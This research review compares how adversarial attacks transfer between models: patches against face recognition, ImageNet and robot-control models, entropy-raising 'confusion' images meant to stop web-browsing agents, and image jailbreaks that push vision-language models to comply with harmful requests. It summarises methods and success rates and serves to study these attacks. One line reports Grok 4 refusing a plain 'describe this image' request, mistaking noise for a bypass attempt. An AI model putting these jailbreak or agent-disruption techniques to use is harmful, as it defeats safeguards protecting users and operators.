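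| Pixel patch, started from the attacker's face | 100% | 36.8% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 6.5% |
| Pixel patch, started from the target's face | 100% | 49.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 7.5% |
| Patch from the face generator | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 34.3% | 17.0% |

In the second row, the usual attack fooled ArcFace every time, but on the other four systems it did no better than pasting in the target's eyes, which takes no optimisation. The generator's patches transferred best to all four. That advantage mostly disappeared when FaceNet was the surrogate, where a pixel patch started from the target's face did better than the generator's on the other two research models.

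Restricting the search helped only when the restriction suited the task. A generator trained on pictures of cars produced patches that fooled ArcFace 98.5% of the time but CosFace only 9.5% of the time. Patches from a generator with random weights couldn't reliably fool even ArcFace. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers because different face-recognition models respond in related ways to face-like features.

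They also tried the idea on ImageNet, placing square patches with unlimited pixel values in the centre of 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target class. The surrogate was ResNet-101, and the generator was BigGAN, which can draw a picture of a requested class. The last two columns show the results for a generated picture of the target class, first pasted in unchanged and then optimised against the surrogate.

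| Patch side | Share of image | Pixel patch on ResNet-101 (surrogate) | Pixel patch on ResNet-50 | Generated picture on ResNet-50 | Optimised generated picture on ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 3.2% | 50.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 89.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 80 | 12.8% | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 19.9% | 100% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 12.9% |
| 120 | 28.7% | 100% | 0.7% | 9.0% | 25.1% |

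Making the pixel patch nine times larger raised its success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-101, from 50% to 100%. The rate never reached 1% on ResNet-50, which shares the surrogate's design, and was at most 1.2% on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. The optimised generated picture's success rate rose steadily with area. Some of that gain comes simply from showing the network a larger picture of the target class, but optimisation nearly tripled the rate at the largest size.

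On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, larger pixel patches transferred somewhat better. Success on VGG-16 rose from 24.8% with an 8×8 patch to 50.9% with a 24×24 patch, which covers over half of the image. With the optimised generated pictures, success rose from 18.9% to 98.8%.

### Ten patches against 127 models

Xiao and colleagues built each patch on one surrogate. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) used three, as Brown and colleagues' method allows, and measured transfer on a much larger scale. The surrogates were AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, all fairly small classifiers. The study made ten patches, each for a different class, such as "banana", "plate" or "electric guitar". Each patch measured 50×50 pixels, or 5% of the image, with no limit on its pixel values. The search included random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels.

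Pintor and colleagues pasted the ten patches onto 5,000 ImageNet photographs, producing 50,000 test images. They ran these through 127 publicly available models, including the three surrogates, and reported 15 in detail. The table shows seven of those 15. Its last column gives the share of images that each model assigned to the patch's class.

| Model | Role | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Gave the patch's class |
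| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Surrogate | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Surrogate | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | Surrogate | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | Unseen | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| Inception v3 | Unseen | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | Unseen | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist attack (Salman) | Unseen | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

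On average, the surrogates predicted the patch's target class for 43% of images, and the 12 unseen models did so for about 4%. The patches still often raised the target class's rank on the unseen models without putting it first. On GoogLeNet, the target class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 32.6% of images.

The unseen models also lost accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure of transfer here because a patch can hide the object in the photograph. Pintor and colleagues therefore also tested randomly generated patches. Models' accuracy with these patches had a correlation of 0.99 with their accuracy on clean images. The correlation fell to 0.85 with the optimised patches, so they affected some models in ways that covering part of the picture doesn't explain.

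Three of the detailed models had been trained to resist small perturbations over the whole image. They almost never predicted the patch's target class, but their accuracy still fell by 13 to 16 percentage points. Since Pintor and colleagues kept the patch size and pixel limit fixed, their results can't show whether a larger patch, or a bounded one, would have transferred better. They do show how much less often an unbounded patch built on three networks succeeds on many different models than on those three.

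### Patches that disable robots

The gap between seen and unseen models is smaller when the unseen models are related to the surrogate. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. The surrogate was OpenVLA, an openly available model. The targets were two versions of OpenVLA-oft, which is OpenVLA fine-tuned with a different recipe, and π0, which has a different architecture, training data and method of producing actions.

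The patch covered 50×50 pixels of a 224×224 image, and its pixels could take any valid value. The attack mainly optimized the patch to move the surrogate's image features as far as possible from their normal values, which requires no labels. Other terms in the objective drew the model's attention to the patch and made the patch's features resemble those of words such as "pick up" and "left". In each round, the attack first used PGD to find changes to the camera image, of at most 2/255, that weakened the patch's effect. It then optimized the patch on the changed image.

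Lu and colleagues measured how often the simulated robot still completed its tasks, so a lower rate means a stronger attack. They built one patch from simulated scenes and another from footage of real robots, and placed both where neither would hide the objects in the scene.

| Target model | No patch | Patch built from simulation | Patch built from real footage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-oft, one model for all four groups of tasks | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
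| OpenVLA-oft, a separate model for each group | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

Against OpenVLA itself, the patches cut task completion from 76.5% to below 3%. A patch of random noise cut it only to 71.7%, so obstruction alone accounts for little of the drop. The attack remained strong on most fine-tuned variants of OpenVLA but lowered π0's completion rate by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

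As with PhysPatch, the attack method affected the results even when the patch size was fixed. On the first model in the table, the robot completed 41.3% of its tasks under the most effective of six earlier patch objectives and 5.8% under the new patch.

Lu and colleagues also varied the area, keeping the pixel values unlimited. When they tested the patch built from real footage on the separately tuned OpenVLA-oft models, task completion was 79.8% with a patch covering 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39.0% at 7% and 20.8% at 10%. A larger area clearly improved transfer here, unlike with the pixel patches on ImageNet. But the robot patch only has to make the robot fail, while the ImageNet patch had to produce one class out of a thousand. Lu and colleagues didn't test random noise at 10%, so obstruction may explain more of the drop at that size.

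They give a mathematical reason why a stronger effect on the surrogate should carry over. Suppose the target's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's, described by a matrix A, with an error that changes by no more than e between the clean image and the patched one. If the patch shifts the surrogate's features by Δz, it shifts the target's by some Δg, where

‖Δg‖₂ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖₂ − e

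and σ is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Once σ·‖Δz‖₂ exceeds e, any further growth in the surrogate's shift guarantees a larger shift in the target.

The guarantee depends on σ not being close to zero and on e staying small. If σ is close to zero because the target ignores a feature that the surrogate uses, the patch can change that feature a lot in the surrogate and barely affect the target. And e has to stay small even when the patch produces features unlike those of any ordinary scene. When Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map between the surrogate and a target, it explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, leaving about 35% unexplained even without a patch.

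## Full-image attacks on multimodal models at ε = 0.01 and ε = 1

AI agents that browse the web often rely on a vision-language model to read the page. In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025) looked for images that a website could display to stop such agents from working. In a small study, they ran the same PGD attack over a whole screenshot at ε = 0.01 and at ε = 1, then tested the resulting images on both the attacked models and models that were not used in the attack.

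### Entropy as the thing to raise

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Before each token, it assigns a probability to everything it could write next. Entropy turns those probabilities into a single number for how undecided the model is:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over the candidate tokens v. H is 0.17 if one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, and 1.39 if four tokens have 25% each. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same H, which is about 1.2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

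The attack gives four small open models the image and a fixed prompt, and computes the entropy of the first token of each answer. PGD then changes the image over 50 steps to raise the average entropy, and the attack keeps the image with the highest average. Hoscilowicz and Janicki counted only the 50 most likely tokens, which caps the entropy at log 50, or about 3.9. Counting only five made the images transfer less well, and counting the whole vocabulary made the search unstable. The models were Qwen3-VL (2 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion), and LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 (7 billion each).

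A model can have high entropy on the first token and still answer correctly, for example when it gives "The" and "This" similar probabilities and then describes the page accurately. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used PGD at 8/255 to change the confidence of four vision-language models while requiring every token of the answer to stay the same. The attack lowered confidence on correct answers and raised it on wrong ones, until nearly all the confidence measures they tested ranked wrong answers above correct ones.

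### Dividing by a noise baseline

Hoscilowicz and Janicki report their results as a ratio:

ratio = H(attacked image) / max( H(clean image), H(noisy image) )

The noisy image is the screenshot with a random change between −ε and ε added to every value. A ratio of 1 means the attack left the model no more undecided than the original screenshot or the noisy image did, whichever left it more undecided.

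Random noise barely changed the entropy, which was below 0.6 for the clean screenshot on every model. The exception was Qwen3-VL at ε = 1, where noise raised it by about 0.2. Noise may have little effect because a model has low entropy when it classifies an image as static with high confidence. The ratio therefore shows that random noise doesn't raise entropy as much as the attack does, but it doesn't show how much of the attack's effect at ε = 1 comes from the screenshot becoming unreadable.

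The comparison also slightly favours the attack. Before clipping to the pixel range, a perturbation with every value at ±ε has an L2 norm √3 (about 1.7) times that of uniform noise with the same ε.

If the baseline entropy were 0.5, the model would be as undecided as if it were choosing among 1.6 equally likely tokens. Ratios of 1.13, 1.65 and 5 would raise that number to 1.8, 2.3 and 12.

### Results on the open models

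The table gives the mean ratio over the four models. For the column on attacked models, one image was built on all four. For the held-out column, each image was built on the two models of one family (Qwen or LLaVA) and tested on a model from the other.

| Budget ε | Step size | Attacked models | Held-out models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.27 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.84 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 5.08 | 1.14 |
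| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 2.30 | 1.10 |

At ε = 0.01, the attack multiplied the entropy of the attacked models by up to 2.30, compared with 5.08 at ε = 1. Most of the effect disappeared on held-out models at both budgets, where the best ratios were 1.13 at ε = 0.01 and 1.65 at ε = 1.

The held-out figures at ε = 0.01 are so close to 1 that there may be no transfer at all. Individual ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.33, and the results include no repeated runs or error bars. The four held-out ratios in each row come from only two pairs of surrogates, since there are only two families of two models. Using two surrogates instead of four probably weakened transfer somewhat.

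### The best step size on the surrogates was the worst for transfer

At ε = 1, smaller steps worked better on the attacked models and worse on the held-out ones. Going from the smallest step (0.005) to the largest (0.5) lowered the mean ratio on attacked models from 5.08 to 3.27 and raised it on held-out models from 1.14 to 1.65. At ε = 0.01, the step size hardly affected the held-out ratio.

This weakens the case for the larger budget. The 1.65 comes from the best of three settings, and an attacker could identify that setting only by testing on the target. An attacker with only the surrogates would choose the step size that worked best on them, which is 0.005 at both budgets. The held-out ratio would then be 1.14 at ε = 1 and 1.10 at ε = 0.01, so removing the bound would gain almost nothing.

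One explanation for the reversal is overfitting to the surrogates. Large steps may jump over fine detail in the loss that only the surrogates have, while small steps follow it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports a similar effect from the number of steps. Its attacks, which optimise an image against CLIP encoders, worked best on Gemini 3.1 Pro after 10,000 steps and slightly less well after more. Against Llama 4 Maverick, however, they kept improving as the steps increased.

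The other explanation is that larger steps produced longer perturbations, which usually transfer better between image classifiers, as Chen and colleagues found. If every step moved each value by the full step size, as a sign step does, 50 steps of 0.005 could move no value by more than 0.25, or about 64/255. That attack would have been bounded in practice, while steps of 0.5 could push most values to black or white almost at once. But the update that Hoscilowicz and Janicki describe multiplies the raw gradient by the step size, so the actual distances depend on how large the gradients were. Without the lengths of the final perturbations, the two explanations can't be told apart. Rerunning the attack with each of the three step sizes until the perturbations reached the same length would separate them and take little compute.

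The averages also make the reversal look more regular than it is. Among the held-out models, LLaVA-1.6 had a ratio of 1.73 with the middle step and 1.03 with the largest. Among the attacked models, Qwen2.5-VL was least affected by the smallest step. With four models, one such exception shifts the mean considerably.

### Seven commercial models

*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (Hoscilowicz and Janicki, 2026), a later version published at the neural-network conference ESANN, describes the tests on commercial models in full. Hoscilowicz and Janicki uploaded the images to LMSYS Arena, a website where people can try many chatbots, with the prompt "Describe this image." They counted an attack as successful if the description clearly had nothing to do with the image. They counted it as a failure if the chatbot recognised the image as noise or described the web page.

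| Budget ε | Step size | GPT-5.1 | o3 | GPT-4o | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 | Nova Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| 1 | 0.05 | false description | false description | false description | refusal | no effect | no effect | false description |
| 1 | 0.01 | false description | no effect | false description | refusal | no effect | no effect | no effect |
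| 0.01 | all tested | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |

With the middle step size, GPT-5.1 described a football match and o3 described an educational display about a "cell factory". In other trials, GPT-4o described a vending machine and GPT-5 described a detailed map of central Europe. Gemini 3.0 called the image corrupted static, arguably correctly. Grok 4 refused to help because it interpreted the image as an attempt to bypass its safety rules.

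At ε = 0.01, every model described the web page accurately. This may be partly because a change of 0.01 is two or three brightness levels, and a website that resizes or compresses an upload could remove much of it. Hoscilowicz and Janicki list resistance to compression and rendering as future work.

Larger steps transferred better on average to the four small open models, and a step size of 0.5 transferred best. That step size fooled none of the seven commercial models, against which the middle step size was the most successful. Perhaps steps of 0.5 left images that the larger models easily identified as noise.

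These tests are weaker evidence than the ratios. Each cell is a single verdict based on the researchers' own reading. The table also has no row for random noise, so we don't know how often GPT-5.1 would have invented a scene for an image of static. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced several of them. However, the tests do measure whether the description is wrong, which is what an attacker cares about.

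### The two versions and the patch

The 2025 version names the homepage of a research group called the CCRU as the starting screenshot, and the 2026 version names the BBC's. Every full-image and held-out ratio is the same in both, to two decimal places, so the later paper doesn't count as a second run of those experiments. Hoscilowicz and Janicki say they tried other websites and saw no substantial differences, but web pages are full of text and flat colour, and results on photographs might differ.

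The patch experiment did change between 2025 and 2026. The attack could alter only a square at the centre of the page, at ε = 1. In 2025 the square was 224×224 pixels on a 1024×576 screenshot, and the best mean ratio on the attacked models was 3.05, with a step size of 0.05. In 2026 the square was 128×128 pixels on a 448×448 screenshot, and the best mean ratio was 1.94, with a step size of 0.5. Both squares cover 8% to 9% of the page.

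In the 2025 version, the smallest step size had almost no effect with the patch (a ratio of 1.02), although it worked best on the whole image. A small area probably has to change a lot to have any effect, and 50 steps of 0.005 may not have been enough. Neither version tested the patch on a model that hadn't been used to build it. That is a serious gap for a tool meant to block agents, because a website's owner won't know which model a visiting agent uses.

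### Budgets between 0.01 and 1

Hoscilowicz and Janicki tested no budgets between ε = 0.01 and ε = 1, which differ by a factor of 100. The smaller budget, about 2.5/255, is well below the usual 8/255 or 16/255.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD at six budgets from 2/255 to 255/255, but tested the images only on the model they were made to attack. On 500 questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 87.4% correctly without an attack, 80.4% at 2/255, 76.8% at 16/255, 67.4% at 128/255 and 51.4% at 255/255, which is no limit.

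Llama 3.2 Vision lost between 5 and 10 points at every budget, with no clear trend. Its accuracy without an attack was only 42.8%, compared with the 75.2% that Meta reports. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own setup. By Carlini and colleagues' rule, a model that still answers half the questions correctly under an unlimited attack suggests that the attack was weak. The attack ran for at most 30 steps. However, accuracy wouldn't necessarily fall to zero even under a perfect attack, because some of the questions can probably be answered without the picture.

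Intermediate budgets matter a great deal for transfer to commercial models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a targeted attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The attack's average success rate was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. Most of the rise was in the range that Hoscilowicz and Janicki did not test.

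The same tests suggest that 50 steps may be too few. At 16/255 the attack succeeded 29.0% of the time after 50 steps, 60.0% after 300 and 62.3% after 500. More steps improved transfer in these tests, but smaller steps reduced it in the confusion attack, so the effect of a more thorough search probably depends on the objective and on what keeps the search from overfitting.

Another attack, in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), succeeded against GPT-5 on 26% of images at 4/255, 82% at 8/255 and 97% at 16/255. Small perturbations can therefore fool commercial models, and the failure at ε = 0.01 is partly due to the use of plain PGD, as Hoscilowicz and Janicki say. But 0.01 is smaller than any budget in these tests, and both attacks were much weaker at 4/255 than at larger budgets.

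A larger perturbation limit doesn't always make an attack more effective, even against the model under attack. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) estimated gradients from a model's outputs to build images that elicit toxic text. On LLaVA, 61.4% of answers were toxic at 16/255 and 60.1% with no limit, but on InstructBLIP the share rose from 55.5% to 64.0%. Attacks with a related goal have sometimes failed to transfer to other models, as the title of *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) indicates.

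### Entropy attacks at 8/255

The closest study to a replication is He, Tian and colleagues (2025), *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models*. They also raised entropy with PGD, but at ε = 8/255, for 300 steps of 2/255, and over many tokens of the answer instead of only the first. They built each image on one of three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B) and tested it on the other two. They measured the fall in CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

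The entropy attacks lowered the score by 0.84 to 0.94 on the model they were built on and by 0.23 to 0.42 on the others. Between a quarter and a half of the drop transferred, even with one surrogate and a budget only three times the 0.01 at which the confusion attack barely transferred. The scores measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that entropy attacks can transfer at a small budget if they run for longer and target more of the answer.

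He and colleagues also ran XTA, an attack designed for transfer that doesn't use entropy, at the same limit of 8/255. It lowered the score by 0.85 to 0.91 on the attacked models and by 0.73 to 0.81 on the unseen ones, so at least 80% of the drop transferred. The choice of objective therefore made a large difference to transfer at the same limit, and the confusion attack's low held-out ratios may be due as much to its use of entropy as to the size of its perturbations.

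## Unbounded images optimised against vision-language models

The Adversarial Confusion Attack used four small open models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* covered more than 40 and set no limit on the size of the perturbation. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues posted it in 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They were looking for image jailbreaks, which are pictures that, when sent with a harmful request, make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Every image they optimised worked on the models that supplied its gradients, but hardly any worked on other models.

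### Building the images

Most open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into features, a small network called the connector converts those features into the same form as the language model's word inputs, and the language model generates an answer from the converted features and the user's text. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly used Prismatic, a family of models that combine different encoders with different language models, and they trained 18 more with newer language models. This let them check whether an image transfers more easily between models that share a part.

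The attack needs a set of harmful requests, each paired with a response that complies. It changes the image to make those responses as likely as possible, which means lowering

L(image) = − Σₘ Σₙ log pₘ(responseₙ | requestₙ, image)

where m runs over the attacked models and n over the pairs. An attack on a group of models only adds terms to the sum. Two of the three sets of pairs had 416 for training and 104 held back for testing, and the third had 48,000 and 12,000.

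Each image measured 512×512 pixels and started as either random noise or an ordinary photograph. The attack ran Adam for 50,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and set no limit on how far the image could move from its starting point. Adam rarely changes a value by much more than the learning rate in one step, so a pixel value could cross its whole range about 50 times, which made the attack unbounded in practice.

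Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone who wanted to cause harm), then rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. A score of 87.5% is therefore an average rating of 4.5, not the share of attacks that worked. Gibberish and answers that only repeat the request score low. The researchers also tried two other automatic judges but dropped them because the judges' verdicts often differed from their own.

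### One model or eight

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was optimised against, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. In 500 steps, Adam could have moved a pixel value by only about half of its range, so the attacks usually succeeded before the images could have changed as much as the attack allowed.

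None of these images transferred to another model, even when the surrogate and the target shared an encoder or a language model. Transfer failed whichever set of requests the attack used and whether the image started as noise or as a photograph.

Adding surrogates had improved transfer in Liu and colleagues' 2016 experiments on image classifiers, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried three different groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including on requests not used to optimise it, but on no model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and ended at about the same loss, which suggests that the additional models did not narrow the search much.

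### Transfer between near-copies

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer between nearly identical models, where it should be easiest. The four models had the same encoder, the same language model and the same random starting weights in the connector. One was trained on a standard set of image-and-text instructions, and the other three on that set plus more data. An image optimised on the first model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. In the original ratings, the others' answers rose from about 1.6 out of 5 to between 2.6 and 3.4.

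Transfer also faded as a single model went on training. One image was optimised against a model that had gone through its training data once. Among later versions of that model, the image worked best on those after 1.25 and 1.5 passes. After three passes the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack.

Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model (two-stage training), while others train the two together from the start (one-stage training). An image optimised against a one-stage model had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, even though both models started from the same weights. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that training the connector alone first amounts to starting the joint training with a different connector. They take the result as strong evidence that the way image features enter the language model matters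 for transfer.

Their last experiment used nine models that each differed from a common base in at most one detail of training. They picked one as the target and attacked one, two or eight of the others. The more models they attacked, the better the image transferred, and with eight the target's score was close to the maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception and resisted even images made by attacking eight models. An attacker will seldom have eight near-copies of a commercial model, but could more plausibly have them for an open model that many people have fine-tuned.

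Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out transferable image jailbreaks. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they say that optimising the images differently might have changed their findings.

All of these models attach a vision encoder to an existing language model. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, a family of models that process images and text in a single network. Their jailbreak images also failed to transfer.

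### The dispute with Niu and colleagues

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) had reported the opposite in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. They optimised images against three versions of MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, and reported success rates of 59% on mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-v2, 33% on InstructBLIP and 28% on LLaVA.

Schaeffer and colleagues aren't sure why the two studies disagree, but they suggest several reasons, including how attacks were scored. Niu and colleagues counted an attack as successful unless the answer opened with a listed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", so answers that made no sense or only rephrased the request would also count as successes.

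Niu and colleagues also didn't report how often the models complied without an adversarial image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the request from one of Niu's published examples of transfer, without the image, it gave a nearly identical answer. The rate Niu reported for LLaVA was also about the same as the rate Schaeffer's group saw from their own models without any attack. Schaeffer's group adds that random sampling alone changed their models' scores by about ten percentage points, more than many of the differences between Niu's conditions.

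The starting image may also have affected the results. Niu and colleagues began with a harmful picture, such as one of a weapon, and paired it with requests on the same subject. They counted answers that partly described the picture, so a model could be scored as jailbroken for describing it.

These objections are convincing for LLaVA but weaker for the two models at 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues directly checked only one request on one model, and without baselines we can't tell how much of the 59% was due to the images. Some transfer to MiniGPT-v2 would also fit their findings, because that model comes from the same family as the surrogates.

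### Too many degrees of freedom

Why would an image that works on eight models fail on a ninth? Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the attack has too many degrees of freedom, meaning too many ways to succeed. They compare it with GCG, a 2023 attack that searches for a short string of text to add to a request. GCG's strings did transfer to commercial chatbots. With N tokens from a vocabulary of V there are V^N possible strings, and with 256 levels for each colour value there are 256 raised to the number of values:

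text: 160,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴

image: 256^(512 × 512 × 3) = 256^786,432 ≈ 10^1,900,000

The paper rounds these to 10^100 and 10^2,000,000. With so many possible images, the search can easily overfit to the models it is attacking. That would explain why attacks on single models succeeded so quickly and why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that larger groups of surrogates probably can't constrain the search enough on their own, and that transfer may need restrictions on the image or a better search method.

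A rough count suggests how an image optimised against eight models could fail to fool a ninth. Eight models and 416 training pairs give 3,328 responses to make likely. If each response had 50 tokens and each token imposed one linear condition on the image, there would be about 166,000 conditions on 786,432 adjustable values. The image could then vary in some 620,000 dimensions without affecting the eight models. A ninth model would probably be sensitive to some of those dimensions, and nothing in the optimisation would push them toward values that fool it. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only an illustration.

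Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, had already made a similar count for a different purpose. A 224×224 image takes up 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, and there are about 10^362,507 possible images of that size, compared with 10^128 possible sequences of 32 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary. They used the comparison to explain why images are easier to attack with than text when the attacker has the model's weights. Their text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and was still weaker. If both arguments are right, the large number of possible images makes the surrogate easy to fool but also makes transfer hard.

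The argument supports a small ε less than it may seem to. At ε = 16/255, each value can take at most 33 levels instead of 256, so the number of possible images falls from about 10^1,900,000 to about 10^1,190,000. That exponent is still more than 10,000 times the exponent for text, and all 786,432 values can still change independently. Tying neighbouring pixels together removes far more freedom. For example, if every 8×8 block had to be a single colour, only 12,288 values would remain, even with no limit on each block's brightness.

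The number of adjustable values can't be the whole explanation. Attacks on ImageNet classifiers also adjust a very large number of values (150,528), yet untargeted attacks often transfer between classifiers. A jailbreak is closer to a targeted attack, since it needs a particular kind of answer, and targeted attacks on one classifier rarely transferred either. But optimising against four surrogate classifiers helped a good deal, while optimising against eight vision-language models didn't help at all unless they were near-copies of the target.

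### Attacks on a model's private representation

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, based on where in the model the attack acts. Models trained on similar data tend to compute similar functions, so a change to the input should affect them in similar ways. But their internal representations (the numbers they compute along the way) can be completely different, so a change made directly to one model's internal numbers may have no meaningful effect on another model.

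They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H internal numbers and w is a list of weights. A second network computes exactly the same function, but an invertible matrix Q scrambles its internal numbers:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

Any change to x has the same effect on both networks. Adding δ to the internal numbers instead changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). The best δ of length ε for attacking the first network points along w, and the share of its effect that carries over to the second is

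R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, R is negative half the time, and its typical size is about √(2 / (πH)). With 4,096 internal numbers, that is about 0.012. The second network feels about one-eightieth of the effect, and half the time in the wrong direction.

The budget ε cancels out of R. R plays the same role here as gradient alignment in Demontis and colleagues' formula. A perturbation would typically have to be 80 times as long to match the effect on the first network.

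Gupta and colleagues argue that this applies to image jailbreaks, even though an image is an input, because an image affects the language model more like a change to its internal activations. Text arrives as tokens from a vocabulary, while the connector writes image features directly into the space where the language model represents words, and each model's connector learns its own way of doing so. When they ran 100 photographs through the Prismatic models they could compare, no two models had similar features at the connector's output. By contrast, text jailbreaks built on two Prismatic models transferred to some of the 14 other models, working up to 100% of the time, but failed completely on others.

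Their account also fits the exceptions that Schaeffer and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions along the way. The versions' internal representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different teams. Attacks on the internal representation transferred consistently between the versions, but almost never between models from different teams.

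They also varied ε on image classifiers, using ten copies of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They built perturbations that pushed images of one class towards another by changing either the pixels or the features at an inner layer, with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.25 to 1. Pixel attacks worked about as well on the other copies as on the surrogates, or slightly less well, while feature attacks transferred much worse. A larger ε made the attacks stronger on the surrogate but didn't improve transfer. Even the smallest budget is about 64/255, so the experiment doesn't test whether a small one would have transferred better.

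The weak point in the argument is the step from pixels to private representations. Classifiers also turn pixels into their own features, yet pixel attacks transfer between them. The theory holds only if the connectors differ so much that a pixel attack on a vision-language model behaves like an attack on its internal representations. Some images with small perturbations, built on image encoders, do fool commercial vision-language models, so pixel attacks can transfer between models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation and that their similarity measures are heuristic. They also cite research suggesting that models' internal representations become more alike as models grow. If so, image jailbreaks may transfer better between today's models than between the ones in these experiments, which date from 2024 or earlier.

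### Four limits compared

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't run a bounded version of their attack, so their results alone can't show whether a limit would have helped. Qi and colleagues tested limits of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 as well as no limit, and report the transfer results for each in their appendix.

Qi and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share the language model Vicuna, and LLaVA with Llama 2 Chat, which had more thorough safety training. Each attack optimised an image to make a set of 66 hateful sentences more likely, running PGD for 5,000 steps of 1/255, enough to cross the pixel range about 20 times. They then paired each image with 1,225 text prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and measured the percentage of outputs that an automatic classifier rated as toxic in at least one of six ways.

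| Surrogate → target | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 57.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.5 | 46.5 |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 49.5 | 52.4 | 41.2 |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2 | 17.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 6.5 |
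| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Average of the six pairs | 26.1 | 35.3 | 31.6 | 32.8 | 30.5 |
| Average on the surrogates themselves | 26.1 | 48.4 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 57.4 |

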